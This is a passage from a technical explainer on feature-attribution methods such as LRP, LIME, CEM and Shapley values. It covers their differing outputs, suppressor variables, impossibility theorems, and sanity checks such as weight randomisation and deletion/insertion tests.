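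According to an appendix, 23 of the 57 usable cases from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus had uninformative heatmaps. But the percentages in the table imply about 145 usable cases, so the exact success rate is uncertain.

It also depends on human judgment, because two people examined each heatmap and decided whether it explained the mistake. On their first attempt, they agreed in 71.4% of the IFEval cases, 50.0% of the MATH cases and 47.4% of the EvalPlus cases. After discussing their definitions, they agreed in 88.2% of a set of EvalPlus cases. People who already know the right answer may find it easy to see a reason in a heatmap.

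A masking experiment provides firmer evidence. In 60 failures, Tan and colleagues hid input tokens in order of relevance until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. On average, they had to hide 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with an earlier version of LRP for transformers and 3.7 with plain gradients. The tokens that AttnLRP ranked highest did affect the mistake, but the test counted as a success even if the model did not choose the right token, and they did not compare the results with hiding tokens at random.

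The choice of foil had a limited effect on the explanations. When the researchers repeated the analysis for 12 failures with three other plausible foils, an average of 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the mistake stayed the same.

Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes on the IFEval failures. When a larger model corrected a mistake, relevance in the instruction, the question and the partial answer became negative. They interpret this as evidence that larger models improve by focusing more on the task, not by exploiting spurious cues. But once the mistake is corrected, the alternative has the higher logit, so the difference being explained is negative. Since relevance scores approximately sum to that difference, most of them would have to shift in the negative direction even if the larger model had found the right token by a shortcut.

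## What the output tells a user and what it does not

LRP, LIME and CEM each explain a different aspect of a prediction, so their results can differ even when every calculation is correct. Many misreadings come from treating an explanation of one aspect as an explanation of another.

### Four questions about one photograph

For the photograph with both a horse and a source tag, the object-and-tag model gives "horse" a score of 5 and "car" a score of 2.5. The methods produce these results when each feature is either fully present or fully absent:

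| Method | Question | Object | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | What share of the score does each feature get? | 3 | 2 |
| LRP, positive-only rule | What share, ignoring negative contributions? | 2 | 3 |
| LIME, very wide kernel | What is the slope of a linear fit to all four copies? | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| LIME, very narrow kernel | What is the slope close to this photograph? | 2 | 2 |
| Pertinent positive | Which smallest set is enough for "horse"? | enough alone | enough alone |
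| Smallest removal | What must go before the class becomes "car"? | must go | must go |

The tag's relevance ranges from 2 to 3, and none of these numbers is a mistake. They differ because the tag's effect depends on whether the horse is present, and each method deals with that differently.

The last two rows show that the tag is sufficient for the prediction but not necessary. If we remove only the tag, the model still predicts "horse", so a user who looks only at the predicted class might conclude that the tag doesn't matter. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe their pertinent positives as both necessary and sufficient, but in this photograph neither feature is necessary, because the other can replace it.

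The methods also differ in what they require:

| | LRP | LIME | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | All weights and unit values | Outputs only | Gradients, or only outputs in a later version |
| Cost of one explanation | About one backward pass | One run of the model per altered copy | Nine searches of 1,000 steps for each feature set |
| What counts as absent | Usually a value of 0 | The chosen replacement value | The chosen background value |
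| Relevance of an absent feature | 0 under the basic rule | Not considered | Can be a pertinent negative |
| Foil | Only in contrastive versions | None | Chosen by the method |

LRP needs the least compute of the three if the network's weights are available, and LIME is the simplest choice if they are not. If a user wants to contrast the prediction with a particular foil, CEM may use a different one, because it selects the foil itself.

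### Location without content

A heatmap shows where the relevance is, but not what the network responds to there. If most of the relevance is on the source tag, the network might be responding to the letters or to the pale strip behind them. Relevance on a horse's flank could reflect its colour, the texture of the coat or the shape of the body. Adding up a pixel's scores for red, green and blue also discards a clue about colour, because scores of 0.5, 0 and 0 give the same total as 0, 0 and 0.5.

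Most relevance methods aim to identify the features a model uses, but not how or why it uses them, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. The locations these methods highlight can also be doubtful. The paper cites a controlled study in which explanation methods favoured visually striking features, even ones absent throughout training. A sharply outlined tag might therefore receive some relevance just because of its edges.

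Text is easier to interpret because the highlighted region is a word, although its position may matter more than its meaning.

### Single predictions

Neither the basic LRP rule nor LIME gives an absent tag any relevance, so a user who sees only the explanation of an untagged horse photograph could easily mistake the object-and-tag model for one that ignores tags. A user who sees a highlighted tag in one photograph could also wrongly assume that tags explain most of the model's predictions, when only a fifth of the horse photographs have one.

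Amoukou and Brunel propose a compromise between explaining one prediction and explaining the whole model. Their method, R-LOCO, trains one model with all the features and further models that each leave out one feature. It records how much each omission worsens the prediction for every example, groups examples with similar results, and assigns each example its group's average.

R-LOCO measures how much a feature helps to predict the label in a region of the data, not how much a particular model relies on that feature. A horse classifier retrained without the tag could still recognise every horse from the object, so R-LOCO would give the tag an importance of about 0, even though the original classifier relies on both the object and the tag.

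### Low scores

A feature with a low relevance score can still affect the model's output. Suppose we reduce the tag's weight in the object-and-tag model's first hidden unit from 3 to 1, so that h1 = ReLU(o + t). For the photograph with both features, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, which gives a horse score of 3. Under the basic rule, the tag gets 1 from h1 and −1 from h2, a total of 0. Removing the tag from this photograph leaves the score at 3. But both hidden units depend on the tag, and adding it to an empty photograph raises the score from 0 to 1.

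Shapley values can hide a feature's influence in the same way. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over every order in which the features could be added. In the original object-and-tag model, the tag adds 3 if it is added before the horse and 2 if added after it, so its Shapley value is 2.5. If a feature raises the output in some combinations and lowers it in others, these effects can cancel, so a feature that influenced the prediction can have a Shapley value of 0, as Amoukou and Brunel note.

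*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes an example of this misreading from a study of cancer trials, which took Shapley values close to 0 as a sign that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results.

### Causes in the world

Relevance scores describe the model's output, not the real-world outcome it predicts. If a loan model gives an applicant's low income a large relevance, raising the income might change the model's decision, but the score does not show that the applicant would then be more likely to repay. In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a genetic condition may cause a symptom that a model uses for diagnosis. Treating the symptom would change the model's output but not cure the condition.

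Even the sign of a score can be misleading. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. The blood glucose reading follows this formula:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Diabetes is 1 if the patient has it and 0 otherwise. Ignoring the noise, a reading of 133 fits a patient without diabetes who ate 120 units of carbohydrates or one with diabetes who ate 20. For the same reading, a good model will therefore lower its estimate of diabetes when the breakfast was larger. This gives the carbohydrates negative relevance, which makes it look as if a large breakfast protects against diabetes, although the two are unrelated in this example.

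Martin and Haufe correct this with a version of Shapley values that accounts for what causes what and gives the breakfast no importance. But the user has to supply the causal structure, which one generally can't infer from the data alone.

### Suppressor variables

The breakfast is a suppressor variable. It has no relation to the label by itself, but it improves predictions because the model can use it to remove noise from another feature. The simplest example comes from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A brain signal z is mixed with noise n, such as a heartbeat, and a second sensor measures only the noise:

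x1 = z + n

x2 = n

The best linear model computes x1 − x2, which equals z. Suppose z is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. In an example with z = 1 and n = 3, x1 is 4, x2 is 3 and the output is 1. The basic LRP rule gives x1 a relevance of 4 and x2 a relevance of −3. If LIME varies the feature values slightly instead of switching features off, its coefficients are close to 1 and −1. The nearest input at which the class changes has x1 = x2 = 3.5, so a counterfactual explanation changes both features. All three explanations include x2, although x2 contains no information about the class.

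A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In a second example from the 2013 paper, the first feature has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second only 0.04. The best linear combination of the two reaches 0.92 and weights the second feature twice as heavily as the first. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

Suppressors are probably common in real data. A disease might affect blood pressure but be equally common at every age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model has to use the patient's age to determine whether a reading is high. In images, lighting and weather can also be suppressors. A hiring model might give weight to a protected attribute such as sex to remove its influence from another feature, so relevance on that attribute does not prove that the model discriminates.

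*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, by Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), extends the example to two features with correlated noise. If c is the correlation and s1 and s2 are the standard deviations of the noise, the best weight for x2 is −c·s1/s2 times the weight for x1, so x2 has a nonzero weight whenever the noise is correlated. Wilming and colleagues show that LIME, counterfactual explanations and the usual forms of Shapley values assign relevance to x2. LRP does too, since its scores for a linear model depend directly on the weights.

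The methods that gave x2 exactly 0 used statistics of the training data as well as the model. One measures how strongly each feature varies with the model's output, and in the simple example only x1 varies with it. A version of deep Taylor decomposition, the theory behind LRP's positive-only rule, can also avoid the problem if its reference input contains only the noise. With n = 3, that reference is x1 = 3 and x2 = 3. The actual input differs from it only in x1, so x1 gets the whole relevance of 1. Unlike ordinary LRP, this version requires first estimating the noise from the training data.

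An earlier experiment, in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021), tested the methods on artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels. The class signal was in two patches on the left side of the image, and a distracting pattern, unrelated to the class, was in the upper left and upper right corners. Linear classifiers trained on 100 datasets of these images were almost always right when the signal was strongest.

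Both LRP and LIME assigned relevance to the upper right corner, which contained no information about the class. In one example, LRP assigned that corner more relevance than the lower left, which contained only the signal. Each method was then scored by how often it ranked a class-related pixel above an unrelated one, where guessing would give 0.5. LIME's median stayed near 0.6 even at the strongest signal, and LRP did moderately well. The best methods, which accounted for how the features varied together, came close to 1.

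### True to the model or to the data

The test arguably penalizes LRP and LIME for describing the model correctly. The model does subtract x2, so an explanation that gave x2 no relevance would leave out half of the calculation. A score of −3 is wrong only if we expect relevance to mean that a feature is related to the label.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to change a feature. In the example with z = 1 and n = 3, if someone edits x2 from 3 to 5 and leaves x1 alone, the output falls from 1 to −1 and the predicted class changes, so the model depends on x2. But if the noise itself rises from 3 to 5, both sensors register it, so x1 becomes 6, x2 becomes 5, and the output stays at 1. Haufe and colleagues mean the second kind of change when they question whether such a model really "uses" its suppressor.

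*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) discusses a similar choice for Shapley values, which can be true to the model by breaking the correlations between known and unknown features, or true to the data by using those correlations to estimate the unknown features. When a model predicted deaths from health records without using body mass index, the version that is true to the data still gave body mass index some importance because it was correlated with features that the model did use.

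Each version did better at a different task. Chen and colleagues took people who might be refused a loan and replaced their features with average values, in the order of importance each version gave. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the version that was true to the model. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the version that was true to the data found more of those genes. They conclude that being true to the model is best for most explanations, since the goal is usually to explain the model.

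That is also the right choice for finding spurious features, because the developer wants to know what the network relies on. But a highlighted feature could still be a shortcut or a suppressor, and Wilming and colleagues' formulas show that choosing the version true to the data doesn't remove suppressors. Checking whether the feature predicts the label on its own in the training data can help tell them apart. A shortcut such as the source tag does and a pure suppressor doesn't, though a real feature can be partly a shortcut and partly a suppressor.

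Checking features one at a time can miss features that predict the label only in combination. For example, a label might be 1 when exactly one of two independent features is present, with each present half the time. Neither feature then predicts the label alone, but together they determine it.

A suppressor can also be a weakness in the model. If a faulty sensor records unrelated noise m as x2, the model computes z + n − m. When m is as strong as n, this is a worse estimate of z than x1 alone.

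### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the scores from some relevance methods are not enough to answer simple questions about a model reliably. Their theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the model's output minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values, have both properties.

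A model with one feature is enough to show the difficulty. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, completeness forces the score to be f(1) − f(0). Consider three models for which f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1:

- The first rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- The second rises to 2 halfway and then falls to 1.
- The third reaches 1 halfway and then stays there.

All three models get a score of 1, but near the input, the first model's output rises with the feature, the second's falls, and the third's stays constant. Similarly, any model with f(1) = f(0) gets a score of 0, however steep it is near 1.

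The general theorem concerns a user who must decide from the scores alone between two kinds of behaviour near an input, such as whether the output reacts to a feature. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a reaction when there is one, and specificity is the chance of correctly finding none. The sensitivity and specificity that can be guaranteed across all the models in question add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. The theorem requires some baseline values outside the neighbourhood of interest and a class of models flexible enough to change their behaviour between that neighbourhood and those values, as neural networks are.

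This is a worst-case result, so the scores may still be informative for networks that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result for curves of the form f(x) = *a*xⁿ − x, where *a* is drawn from a normal distribution. For some baselines, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction in more than a quarter of cases.

The theorem does not cover LIME, because LIME's scores need not add up to any particular total. LRP's basic rule conserves relevance, but in networks with biases the inputs' scores usually don't add up as completeness requires, so the theorem does not apply directly to LRP either. This does not prove either method reliable.

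Bilodeau and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and plain gradients. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used the scores to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. However, the image tests treated single pixels as features, while LIME normally uses superpixels, so the tests do not show how well LIME identifies something as large as a source tag.

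Running the model repeatedly can answer a sufficiently specific question without relevance scores. Suppose a model's output cannot change faster than its input, and we want to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%. Bilodeau and colleagues' formula gives a 92% chance of detecting this with five random trials. For ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate that a chance above 90% requires about 20,000 trials. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

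*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, in a computer-checked proof. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose every horse photograph had a source tag. One training run might produce a model that relies on the horse, and another an equally accurate model that relies on the tag. A faithful ranking would have to change between the two runs, unless it left the two features unranked. A complete ranking that stayed the same would be wrong about one of the models. The theorem applies to every ranking method, including LRP and LIME, but it does not rule out a faithful ranking for a single trained model.

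### How often methods disagree

Haufe and colleagues report that different methods often give inconsistent explanations. They warn that a company required to justify a decision could exploit this by choosing whichever explanation suits it.

How much the explanations differ depends on what one compares. For the photograph with both horse and tag, LRP and LIME both mark the two features as evidence for "horse", but they rank different features first.

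How much a change in the method alters the feature ranking also varies widely in tests on real models. For one of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' gene models, two versions of LRP ranked the inputs almost identically. In Burger's census tests, however, changing only how LIME draws its samples usually changed which feature ranked as most important.

Two explanations may disagree because they explain different class scores or treat absent features differently, so these are worth checking first. Agreement does not prove that the explanations are correct, because methods can have the same limitation. For example, neither the basic LRP rule nor LIME accounts for absent features.

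## Testing whether an explanation follows the model

Agreement between explanations proves little, so the next step is to compare them with the model. A practitioner can change the model and check whether the heatmap changes, or change the input and check whether the output changes as the heatmap implies. They can also try the method on data for which the right explanation is known. Changing the model comes first because it is quick, and a method that fails this test is rarely worth testing further.

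### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed replacing a network's weights with random numbers and computing the heatmap again. Everything the network has learnt is in its weights, so if the heatmap looks the same as before, the method can't be showing what the network learnt.

They randomised the output layer first and then worked downwards until the whole network was random, computing a new heatmap at each stage. They compared the heatmaps by several measures, including the rank correlation between their pixel scores. Another measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two pictures and equals 1 if the pictures are identical.

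Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their heatmaps changed when parts of the network were made random. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its heatmaps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues found that such heatmaps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a network or training data. A crisp outline of the object is therefore no evidence that a method explains the network.

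With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird in a photograph remained visible in the heatmap after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original ones. The rank correlation between signed scores fell to about 0 almost at once, while the correlation between absolute scores stayed higher. The outline survives because these methods multiply by the pixel values, which carries the image into the heatmap. The basic LRP rule also multiplies by the pixel values, so this test should compare its signed scores instead of judging the heatmaps by eye.

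In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learnt nothing about the real classes, and its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing. A method that gives the same heatmaps for this network as for a properly trained one is insensitive to the relationship between images and labels. Gradients and Grad-CAM passed again, while guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its class. This test takes longer because it requires training another network.

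### Why some LRP heatmaps ignore the last layers

The 2018 experiments did not include LRP's alpha-beta or positive-only rules. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested these and several related methods on a small network for CIFAR-10 and two large ones for ImageNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 validation images. With many of the methods, the SSIM stayed close to 1 even after they had randomised some of the convolutional layers. (They also confirmed a bug in the 2018 code that had kept guided backpropagation's heatmaps identical when early layers were random. The method still ignored the last layer in their own version.)

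Their explanation starts from the positive-only rule. Under this rule, each unit passes its relevance to the units below in shares that are never negative. We can write the shares for one layer as a matrix of non-negative numbers, and the whole backward pass multiplies these matrices together. Suppose that each layer has two units. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, and the second passes on 40% and 60%. If the same shares apply in every layer, relevance spreads as follows:

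| Layers passed | Relevance that began at the first unit | Relevance that began at the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% and 30% | 40% and 60% |
| 2 | 61% and 39% | 52% and 48% |
| 3 | 58.3% and 41.7% | 55.6% and 44.4% |
| 5 | 57.2% and 42.8% | 57.0% and 43.0% |

After five layers, it hardly matters where the relevance began. The columns of the combined matrix have become almost the same, which mathematicians describe as approaching rank 1. A rank-1 matrix can be written as C = cγᵀ, where c and γ are vectors. If v is the relevance that arrives from the layers above, the result is:

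Cv = c(γᵀv)

The part in brackets is a single number, so the upper layers determine only the heatmap's magnitude and sign. Its pattern, c, is always the same. Software normally rescales heatmaps before displaying them, which removes the differences in magnitude.

Sixt and colleagues proved that this happens for long products of non-negative matrices under certain conditions, for example that no column is entirely 0 in the limit. Because real networks have a limited number of layers, the researchers also measured how close such networks come to this limit. They replaced the relevance in an upper layer with two random vectors, passed both down, and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction. Nearly all the methods reached at least 0.99. With the positive-only rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even in the small six-layer network.

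The alpha-beta rule has negative shares, which could prevent this, but the usual setting of α = 2 and β = 1 produced too few of them. With α = 5 and β = 4, the effect was weaker in VGG-16 but still considerable in ResNet-50. Larger values prevented it but made the heatmaps noisy.

The basic rule avoids this failure because it is equivalent to gradient times input, and a product of gradients does not approach rank 1. DeepLIFT, a related method that compares each unit's value with its value for a reference input, avoids it because it lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT failed too. LIME is also unaffected because it never passes relevance through the network.

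Using different LRP rules for different layers, the usual practice in image networks, helped only partly. In VGG-16, randomising the last layers made some areas of the heatmap stronger and others weaker, but the fine detail within each area stayed the same. In ResNet-50, using different rules did not solve the problem. Contrastive LRP did not solve it either, because it subtracts one heatmap from another that is almost identical.

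These results explain why the positive-only rule gives nearly the same heatmap for the cat class as for the dog class on the same photograph. They also suggest that the rule could mislead a developer checking for spurious features. Suppose the developer retrained only the last layer of a horse classifier so that it ignored source tags. A positive-only heatmap might still highlight a tag, because the earlier layers still respond to it.

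*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a similar failure in SplitLRP, a more recent variant that uses separate non-negative matrices for positive and negative weights. Randomising the last three layers of VGG-16 left the rank correlation with the original heatmaps at about 1.00 but lowered the SSIM to between 0.45 and 0.56, so whether the method passed could have depended on the similarity measure.

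### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defend LRP, which several of them had helped to develop, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They covered the regions that each method marked as most relevant in 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred patches and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which is almost the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation test.

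One reason, they argue, is that the randomisation test gives noisy heatmaps better scores. SSIM depends on how far two heatmaps vary together, and two sets of random scores do not. A method that ignored the network and coloured pixels at random would therefore get nearly the best possible result. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so the test gives them an unfair advantage.

Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising the upper layers preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can respond to it, whatever its weights, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Units with large values also tend to remain influential. If one group of units has values at least ten times those of another group of the same size, the smaller values have at most about a 3% chance of contributing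 more to a positive, randomly weighted sum.

Skip connections preserve even more information because they copy a layer's input past its random weights and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The heatmap barely changed, as it should if the network was still doing much the same thing.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation has any effect. But these reasons don't fully address the results of Sixt and colleagues, who also changed the class being explained while leaving the network alone. The SSIM between heatmaps for the correct class and a random class was very close to 1 for the failing methods, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Noise may have lowered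 the scores of the other methods, but it doesn't explain why the failing methods produced nearly identical heatmaps for different classes. Covering the most relevant regions would not expose this fault. In a photograph with one main object, a heatmap of everything that activated the network will highlight the important pixels even if it looks the same for every class.

The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) combined several objects in each image and let only one determine the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation then both highlighted the right object, and their heatmaps looked different from those of a random network. Both methods therefore passed, although guided backpropagation had failed the original test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes another modification of the test, which averages the heatmaps for several noisy copies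 of the input to reduce the influence of random variation.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer another explanation of why heatmaps change little after randomisation. They argue that methods such as guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP partly reconstruct the input. For example, suppose a layer has eight weight vectors pointing in the eight main compass directions, and the input points north. ReLU activates only the units whose weights point north, north-east and north-west. If a method adds these three vectors with equal positive factors, their east and west components cancel and the result points north, like the input. An ordinary gradient might give the north-west vector a negative factor, and the result would point roughly north-east.

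In an image network, these vectors have one entry per pixel value, so a vector that points in the same direction as the input looks like the photograph. Random weights point evenly in all directions, which improves the reconstruction. A trained network loses some of the background because its upper layers do not respond to it.

Zheng and colleagues tested this account against the earlier ones. They removed most of the upper layers' weights instead of randomising them, and the heatmaps changed considerably. They take this as evidence against the rank-1 argument, but removing so many weights could leave columns of zeros, which the theorem's conditions exclude. They then started the backward pass from only the largest or only the smallest active units in a layer. In the upper layers the heatmaps were the same, which suggests that large values are not what preserves them. The rank-1 argument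 also predicts this result, at least for the positive-only rule, but unlike input alignment it does not cover guided backpropagation.

The problem remains in newer architectures. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) randomised all the layers of a vision transformer and found that heatmaps from the alpha-beta rule kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of any method tested. In VGG-16, heatmaps from the epsilon rule kept a correlation of 0.341. Relevance took very different routes through the trained and random networks, which shows that the backward calculation responded to the weights, but this is little help to a user who sees only the heatmap.

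A practitioner can therefore first explain a different class, then randomise the last few layers, comparing signed scores each time. If neither change visibly alters the heatmap, it should not be used to judge what the prediction depended on. A method that responds to both may still be wrong, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method can pass the weight and label tests and still be useless for the task at hand.

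### Deleting and inserting features

Several of the earlier comparisons used deletion and insertion tests, which examine the trained network itself. A deletion test replaces the most relevant features first. If the heatmap is faithful, the class score drops quickly and the area under its curve is small. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the most relevant features first, so a larger area is better.

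The object-only model, whose horse score is 3o, makes a simple test case. Two heatmaps explain its prediction for a photograph with both a horse and a source tag. One ranks the horse first and the other falsely ranks the tag first:

| First in the ranking | Scores during deletion | Area | Scores during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 3, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 3, 3 | 2.25 |
| Tag | 3, 3, 0 | 2.25 | 0, 0, 3 | 0.75 |

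Both tests show that the alarm is false. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines them by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, which would give 1.5 for the correct heatmap and −1.5 for the false one.

The tests are less informative for the object-and-tag model, because its horse score falls from 5 to 3 to 0 whichever feature is removed first. The curves also use only the order of the features, so a heatmap that gives the horse all 5 points and the tag none does as well as one that divides the points equally. In a real photograph, a tag given no points would probably rank among the patches of sky and grass. The score would stay high for longer than it should, but the difference might be small.

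The choice of replacement value causes a larger problem, because it can change how the deletion test ranks explanation methods. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found this in *Back to the Baseline*, which tested more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 with 11 kinds of replacement, including noise, a constant colour and shuffled pixels.

Even with a linear model, which feature appears more important can depend on how the test changes the features. Suppose the score is a + 3b, with a = 4 and b = 1. Replacing a with 0 lowers the score by 4 and replacing b with 0 lowers it by 3, so a appears more important. If we instead add the same amount of noise to either feature, the score changes three times as much for b. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, gradient times input is among the best methods when the test replaces features with 0, and the plain gradient is among the best when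 it adds uniform noise.

Insertion rankings looked more stable, but this was because the test begins with an entirely blank, blurred or noisy image. On average, 80% of the insertion score therefore came from images unlike anything in the training data. A method can score well by restoring whatever most quickly makes the image look normal, whether or not the prediction depended on it. Most of the deletion score came from images that still resembled real ones.

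Picard and colleagues found that the replacements that removed the most information also made the images most unusual. The network confidently assigned a class to most of the fully replaced images, although a person would see nothing in them, so these images were not neutral either.

Realistic inpainting does not solve this problem. Picard and colleagues consider a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful heatmap highlights the snow, so the deletion test removes it first, but the inpainting network fills the gap with more snow based on the surroundings. The husky score stays high, so the correct heatmap appears wrong. Inpainting is therefore least suitable when the background is the spurious feature.

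An alternative is to take the replacement pixels from an image constructed so that all the values entering the network's last layer are 0. This removed more information while keeping the images closer to the training data, but the replacement must be computed separately for each network. A simpler precaution is to repeat the test with two or more replacements, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* does. If the best-scoring heatmap changes with the replacement, the test hasn't established which heatmap is more faithful.

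Remove-and-retrain masks the training images according to an explanation and trains a new network on them, so that masked images are no longer unusual. But the new network is not the one being explained, and it may rely on features that the original ignored. The method's results also differ from those of weight randomisation. Sixt and colleagues note that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse than a random ranking under remove-and-retrain, although only guided backpropagation has the problem with later layers.

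Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, extended this method to test plain gradients. They trained one new network on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, and another on images that kept only those with the smallest. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the first network should be more accurate than the second.

For ordinary ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever the images kept less than 40% of the pixels, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were better for predicting the class. The difference was positive for networks that had undergone adversarial training, which uses inputs slightly altered to cause mistakes. Results were less consistent for simpler networks. Those without adversarial training passed on photographs of house numbers,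 but their gradients were no better than a random ranking on pictures of clothing.

### Using data with a known answer

Retraining shows which pixels can predict the label, but not which ones the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset that let them determine which pixels a network used. Each image consists of two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

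The networks reached 99.99% accuracy on new images. A network may not use the data as intended, so Shah and colleagues also blanked out the square pattern. The predictions stayed the same for almost every image. A faithful explanation should therefore highlight the digit and ignore the pattern.

The gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues suspected that the ordinarily trained networks' gradients were highlighting every position where a digit appears in some other image, which they call feature leakage. To check this, they made a second dataset in which the digit was always at the top. On this dataset, the gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted only the digit.

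They also proved a version of this result for a very wide network with one hidden layer. In a small example, each input has ten numbers, and the class signal appears in one of the first five. The gradient has the same size at all five of these positions, although four of them contain no signal in that input. It is 0 at the other five, where the signal never appears.

The same thing happens in the object-and-tag model. For a photograph with a horse and no tag, the gradient with respect to the tag is 2. This is misleading as an explanation of the prediction, because the photograph has no tag. But the gradient correctly indicates that adding a tag would raise the score from 3 to 5, so a gradient in an empty corner might still be a useful hint about the model.

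Shah and colleagues' main experiments test plain gradients, so they do not show how well LRP would perform. The basic LRP rule gives blank pixels no relevance, but it might still highlight the lines of the square pattern.

Another option is to explain a transparent model as if it were a black box, then compare the explanation with how the model is known to work. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) calls this a white-box check. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME this way on small decision trees and logistic regressions. Passing such a test shows that a method can work, but a large network may be much harder to explain. Explanations can also be deliberately manipulated, so good results on a test model do not guarantee a faithful explanation of someone else's model.

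### When the heatmap moves onto the object

It is tempting to use the location of an object as the known answer, but a method can localise well without being faithful.

*FedXCrop* (2026) compared SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, with Grad-CAM on a network that recognises crop diseases. SmoothGrad pointed to the diseased part of a leaf more often. But after the researchers randomised the output layer, SmoothGrad's heatmaps for 40 images of apple leaves still had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. Disease spots have strong edges, so a method that mostly follows the structure of the image could find them while depending little on the classifier.

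*Playing the Network Backward* also found that the method that best locates an object is not necessarily the most faithful to the model. On a vision transformer, its modified alpha-beta rule placed relevance inside the object's outline better than any other method, scoring 0.711 against 0.644 for AttnLRP. But AttnLRP did better when the most relevant pixels were replaced, scoring 6.43 against 7.48 (lower is better). A version of the modified rule tuned for faithfulness scored 6.78, still worse than AttnLRP.

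The distinction is especially important when developers train a network to produce better heatmaps. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues studied this in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), using 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients. They trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of tumour, once normally and once with an additional objective that rewarded the network if its Grad-CAM heatmap changed in the same way as the scan when the scan was flipped or cropped. They used the tumour outlines only to evaluate the heatmaps.

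| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% | higher |
| Most relevant pixel inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% | higher |
| Share of relevance inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% | higher |
| Insertion area | 0.73 | 0.78 | higher |
| Deletion area | 0.36 | 0.41 | lower |
| Removal of whole regions | 0.57 | 0.57 | higher |

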